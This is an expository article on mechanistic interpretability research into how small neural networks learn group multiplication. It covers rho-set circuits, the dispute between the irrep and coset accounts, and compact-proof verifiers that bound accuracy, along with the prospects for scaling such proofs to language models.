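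Wu and colleagues made their claim more modest when they revised the paper. In the abstract of the first version, titled *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, they wrote that their description "unifies the explanations of previous works". In the revised version, they called it "a step towards unifying" them. The later wording suits the evidence better, because all the networks they examined were irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated, but only about half fit the full circuit.

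### Why some irreps are more common

The size of the ρ-set offers a new explanation for why networks learn the standard irrep more often than sign-standard, although both have dimension 4. The smallest useful ρ-set has five vectors for the standard irrep and ten for sign-standard, so covering all pairs takes 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Wu and colleagues wrote that ordering the irreps by the size of their smallest ρ-set reproduces the 2023 ordering by how often networks learned each one.

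| Irrep of S5 | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons needed | Frequency in the 2023 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 2 | Among the most common |
| Standard | 5 | 25 | Among the most common |
| Five-dimensional, first | 6 | 36 | Less common |
| Sign-standard | 10 | 100 | Less common |
| Five-dimensional, second | 10 | 100 | Less common |
| Six-dimensional | 20 | 400 | Never learned |

For the second five-dimensional irrep, Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors. That would require 144 neurons, but the network has only 128, and the 2023 networks did learn this irrep. The 12 looks like a mistake for 10, because the subgroup they give for this irrep has 12 elements, and a vector fixed by 12 of the 120 permutations has 120/12 = 10 images.

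Even with this correction, set size only partly fits the results. It separates standard from sign-standard, and it explains why a network with 128 neurons never learned the six-dimensional irrep. But Chughtai and colleagues found the three less common irreps at about the same rate. If the number of neurons were the main factor, the first five-dimensional irrep, with 36, should have been nearly as common as the standard one. Something else presumably matters too, such as the margin by which each irrep separates right answers from wrong ones.

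### Theory from 2026

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) began to explain why training leads to weights of this kind. They studied a similar network for any finite group and proved that, from almost every random starting point, training drives each neuron to a single nontrivial irrep, together with its complex conjugate if that is a different irrep. The neuron's coefficient matrices end up with rank one, and the output matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had found these relations by inspection. He, Wang and colleagues showed that the other possible end points are either unstable or reachable only from a negligible set of starting points.

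The theorem covers networks that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, train on the whole multiplication table, and have outputs close to zero. Under that last approximation, each neuron trains independently of the others, so the theorem can explain the structure within a neuron, but not why neurons share the vector a or cover every pair. Wu and colleagues argue heuristically that sharing the vector helps give every input pair the same margin, which the best solutions must have according to earlier theory.

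*Sequential Group Composition*, by Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, describes rank-one coefficients as "essentially" equivalent to ρ-sets, which overstates the similarity. Rank one gives weights of the form a · ρ(g)b, but it does not require b to come from a small set that ρ permutes. The paper's rank-one construction uses coordinate vectors, which the matrices of an irrep need not permute. It also uses 768 neurons for a four-dimensional irrep, while a ρ-set circuit can work with 25.

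*Sequential Group Composition* proves that, with the usual encoding of the inputs and very small starting weights, networks learn low-dimensional irreps first. In the experiments of He and colleagues, high-dimensional irreps took a larger share of the neurons, probably because random starting weights contain more of them. These results need not conflict, since the first concerns the order of learning and the second the final number of neurons. But both effects depend on dimension, so neither distinguishes standard from sign-standard, which have the same dimension. Of these explanations, only the size of the ρ-set distinguishes them.

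### An experiment that still sets irreps against cosets

In June 2026, Brook posted experiments on the forum LessWrong, treating the dispute between the first two accounts as open. The experiments compare two groups of 104 elements, the dihedral group (the symmetries of a regular 52-gon) and the dicyclic group, which have identical character tables but different subgroups. Small transformers learned the dihedral group in 129 of 138 runs and the dicyclic group in 112, and typically took about twice as long to learn the dicyclic group.

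Brook then tested whether a simple classifier could predict the coset of the product better from the network's internal state than from the irreps the network used. On average it could not, for either group, and Brook concluded that cosets add nothing beyond the irreps. If the weights are projected ρ-sets, this result is expected, because the irrep structure already contains the coset information. It therefore does not favour either account. The test also covered only normal subgroups, those whose left and right cosets coincide, so it left out the dihedral group's reflection subgroups, the closest counterpart to the subgroups that matter most in S5.

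The difference in learning speed is more informative, since neither of the first two accounts predicts it. Brook traced the delay to the dicyclic group's quaternionic irreps, which cannot be written with real matrices of the same dimension and which formed last in training. The size of the ρ-set may explain the delay, though nobody has tested this. In the dihedral group, a reflection can fix a nonzero vector, so a faithful two-dimensional irrep has a ρ-set of 52 vectors. In a faithful quaternionic irrep, only the identity fixes any nonzero vector, so the smallest ρ-set has 104. Covering all pairs would take thousands of neurons in either case, so the networks may well use some approximation. In preliminary work on quaternionic irreps, Wu and colleagues found coefficient matrices of rank four, so the circuit for S5 does not apply to them unchanged.

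## Testing the explanations with compact proofs

Stander and colleagues' interventions had the same effects on networks for which the coset explanation is false, so Wu and colleagues looked for a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a proof that a network gives the correct output for at least a certain share of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had introduced this method earlier in 2024 in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

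We can always prove a network's accuracy by running it on every input, which takes a lot of computation but no understanding of the network. We can also prove without any computation that the accuracy is at least 0%, but this bound is vacuous because it is true of every network. Between these extremes, running a perfect network on half of its inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%. An explanation of how the network works should let us do better by treating many inputs as one case, so that we can prove a higher bound with the same computation or the same bound with less. Gross and colleagues call this kind of proof a compact proof.

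They first tried the idea on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so all of them can be tested, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore check only sequences with at most three different values and use the worst result as a bound for the rest. This took about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that used more of the explanation took about 16 times fewer operations than that, but guaranteed only 70.2%.

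The guarantee shrinks because no explanation covers everything in the weights. The leftover parts look like noise and mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. Gross and colleagues named this the main obstacle to applying the method more widely.

### How the verifier works

Wu and colleagues wrote a four-step program, which they call a verifier, that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

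1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find its margin, the amount by which the right answer outscores the best wrong answer.
3. For each pair of inputs, find an upper limit on how much of this margin the real network could lose by differing from the idealised one.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds the limit. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

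The proof rests on one inequality. For inputs x and y and any wrong candidate z,

real(xy) − real(z) ≥ [ideal(xy) − ideal(z)] − |ideal(z) − real(z)| − [ideal(xy) − real(xy)]

where real and ideal are the scores in the two networks. The first bracket is at least the margin, and step 3 limits the sum of the other two terms. For example, if the margin is 10 and no score differs by more than 4 between the networks, the right answer wins by at least 2 in the real network.

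A false explanation cannot inflate the bound, because the verifier does not assume that any part of the explanation is true. If the idealised network does not resemble the real one, the guarantee shrinks because the limit in step 3 is large. It also shrinks if the idealised network resembles the real one but does not solve the task, because the margin is then zero or negative.

For the ρ-set explanation, the second step takes very little compute. The explanation lists each neuron's irrep, its ρ-set, the vectors a, b and b′, and a scale. The verifier checks that the irrep's matrices permute each ρ-set, that a is the same throughout each circuit, and that all pairs of b and b′ have equal strength. The idealised network is then bi-equivariant, so its margin is the same for every pair of inputs. The verifier therefore needs to run the idealised network only once, with the identity as both inputs,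 instead of 14,400 times.

The third step must cover every pair, but it need not compute all 120 scores for each one. The gap between the two networks' scores is a sum of dot products between weights and neuron activity, and a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The verifier finds the longest weight vector once, then computes only the lengths of the activity vectors for each pair. This reduces the work by a factor of 120, but it assumes that every error points in the most harmful direction.

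### What the guarantee costs

With m neurons and a group of |G| elements, brute force takes on the order of m|G|³ operations, and the ρ-set verifier takes on the order of m|G|². For 128 neurons and 120 elements, that is about 221 million operations for brute force and 1.8 million for the verifier. The measured times were much closer, at 2.20 seconds and 0.75 seconds. The operation counts leave out constant factors, and for such a small network the overhead of the verifier's separate steps probably cancels most of its advantage.

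The 0.75 seconds do not include finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues automated the search, but the clustering step that recovers the ρ-sets was fragile, so they ran the search several times for each network and kept the explanation with the highest bound. Choosing the highest is legitimate because every bound the verifier returns is valid. However, three runs of the verifier already take longer than brute force. For networks of this size, the proofs help judge explanations but do not make measuring accuracy faster.

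### Results for S5

| Explanation | Networks | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (brute force) | All 100 | 100% |
| Cosets | All 100 | 0% |
| ρ-sets | All 100 | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets | The 55 that fit the explanation | 91.7% |

In 0.75 seconds, brute force could cover about a third of the inputs and guarantee about 34% accuracy. The ρ-set average of 50.4% is higher, but few networks were near the average. About half had a bound close to 100%, and most of the others had a bound of 0%.

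The bound was at least 95% for 45 networks. All of these were among the 55 that fit the explanation, because the means in the table imply that the 45 that did not fit contributed almost nothing to the overall average. The other ten that fit had an average bound between 54% and 77%.

The 91.7% figure needs some caution. Wu and colleagues identified the misfits by examining networks with poor bounds and looking for the reason, so the 55 networks were partly selected because the proof worked for them. The average over all 100 networks does not have this selection bias.

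### Networks that do not fit

The networks that don't fit the explanation depart from it in two ways. In some, the vector a varies from neuron to neuron, so the argument for bi-equivariance fails. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training had left them in a poor local minimum. Their a vectors still all lay in a two-dimensional plane, a structure that nobody has yet explained.

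In other networks, the neurons do not cover every pair (b, b′) from the ρ-set. Wu and colleagues speculated that such a network approximates the full sum the way networks for modular addition approximate an integral.

The explanation covers fewer networks on other groups. It did not fit 48% of the networks on S4, the 24 permutations of four objects, or 78% of those on A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects. Missing pairs were more common where the ρ-sets were large compared with the group. One ρ-set that networks learned on A5 consists of the 12 corners of an icosahedron, or one vector for every five group elements, while the standard irrep of S5 needs only one for every 24. A shortage of neurons does not seem to be the main reason, because Wu and colleagues gave the A5 networks 256 neurons instead of 128 and this made little difference.

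They also tried to bound the loss, which measures how confident the network is in the right answer, but got no meaningful results. The proofs therefore account for the network's accuracy but not its confidence. A low loss requires a much larger margin than a correct answer does. If a proof guarantees that the right answer scores at least 1 higher than any other, the network is certainly correct, but the loss could still be as high as 3.8, compared with 4.79 for uniform guessing. Guaranteeing a loss of one in a million would require a margin of about 18.6.

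### The fairness of the coset test

Wu and colleagues wrote the verifier for the coset account themselves, so a bound of 0% might reflect their choices more than the account. For each neuron, the verifier takes a subgroup and a coset. It averages the input weights over the cosets, gives all candidates outside the neuron's coset the same output weight, and sets the output bias to zero. Where the account doesn't specify something, the verifier assumes the worst case.

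The two neurons from Stander and colleagues' illustration show how much this weakens the bound. When the product does not move object 5 to place 1, their combined output averages 4, but the verifier counts only the minimum, 2. If a network has only one of the two neurons, the verifier counts 0, because that neuron outputs 0 in half of these cases. The verifier also takes the minimum for each test separately, although no pair of inputs can be the worst case for all 25 tests at once. The resulting margins were above zero but far smaller than the differences between the real and idealised networks.

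The coset account also leaves out the large output bias, whose whole range would have counted against every pair of inputs. Wu and colleagues therefore trained new networks without a bias for this test. In these networks, the bias pattern appeared in each neuron's output weights instead, so the weights outside a neuron's coset were no longer equal. This may be why the bounds stayed at 0%.

A less pessimistic verifier might prove a useful bound from the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues conceded that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, since there is no formal rule for turning an informal explanation into a bound. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but they don't consider a poor bound strong evidence against one. The result shows that the coset explanation, as published, leaves a lot unspecified, though the neurons could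 still be using cosets.

Wu and colleagues say in their abstract that "explanations from previous works" gave no useful bounds, but they describe no separate verifier for the 2023 matrix algorithm. It is hard to see how they could have built one, because that account does not specify how the ReLU multiplies matrices and so does not determine an idealised set of weights. Comparing the network's scores with the traces directly would mean computing every score, which is brute force.

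### What a tight bound establishes

A bound near 100% means that on almost every input, the real network is close enough to a ρ-set network to give the same answer. The proof compares the two networks' weights neuron by neuron, not just their outputs. An intervention can show that a component matters, but the proof must also show that the parts of the network the explanation leaves out don't change the result.

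However, the bound does not show that the explanation is the only one, because a different description could lead to an equally tight bound. The speed of the proof also matters, since brute force gives a perfect bound without any explanation.

The proof also doesn't test the explanation of why the right answer scores highest. It relies on bi-equivariance, but the verifier computes the margin directly in a single run. For irreps such as sign-standard, where Wu and colleagues had only a heuristic argument, a tight bound confirms that the right answer scores highest but doesn't show why.

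### Can the method scale?

In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (March 2025), Filan asked Gross how far the method could go. Gross had co-written both papers, and Filan had managed Wu's research during the group multiplication project. Gross said that "essentially all" of the proof for groups deals with error terms, while checking the idealised network takes very little work. He called current interpretability work "horrible" when judged purely by compact proofs, but added that most of it aims to discover structure, not to provide certainty.

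Gross did not expect useful compact proofs about models such as GPT-4 as companies deploy them. Most explanations more complicated than "the network treats these two inputs the same" would probably make the bound vacuous. Gross saw a better chance in high-stakes settings, where developers might accept the drawbacks of changing a network to match a partial explanation. Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross were working on a paper about this, *Fine-Tuning Neural Networks to Match Their Interpretation*. The guarantee would then apply to the altered network, so it would be less informative about how the original worked.

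Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, listed that paper as forthcoming in May 2025. They drew criteria for good explanations from the philosophy of science and used the dispute over group multiplication as their opening example. Of the four methods they assessed, they considered compact proofs promising because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity, but they wrote that nobody yet knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Jaburi is also an author of the paper on groups, so this endorsement is not independent.

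ARC, a research organisation that supported the original work on compact proofs, is more pessimistic. It considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" and values the work mainly as a starting point for alternatives. Gross told Filan that one alternative is to prove things only about the structured parts of a network and estimate the rest by sampling. This would give up certainty, but researchers would no longer have to treat random errors as if they all pointed the same way.

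Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Compact Proofs*, a 2024 talk by Gross's team at the Topos Institute, gave automation as one reason for wanting a measure of understanding. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), on which Gross is a corresponding author, describes a way to automate the proofs using a crosscoder, a model trained to describe a network's activity in many layers at once as a combination of a few features. The proof uses the crosscoder's description as the idealised network and bounds the error layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error from the one before. If each of four layers can triple it, an error at the start can be 81 times as large by the end.

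The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. Much of the error comes from features that interact at the same neuron, so the team trained new crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, a penalised crosscoder retained 63% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for a standard one. The penalty makes the network's computation easier to describe, but the error terms are still too large for a useful guarantee about the full model.
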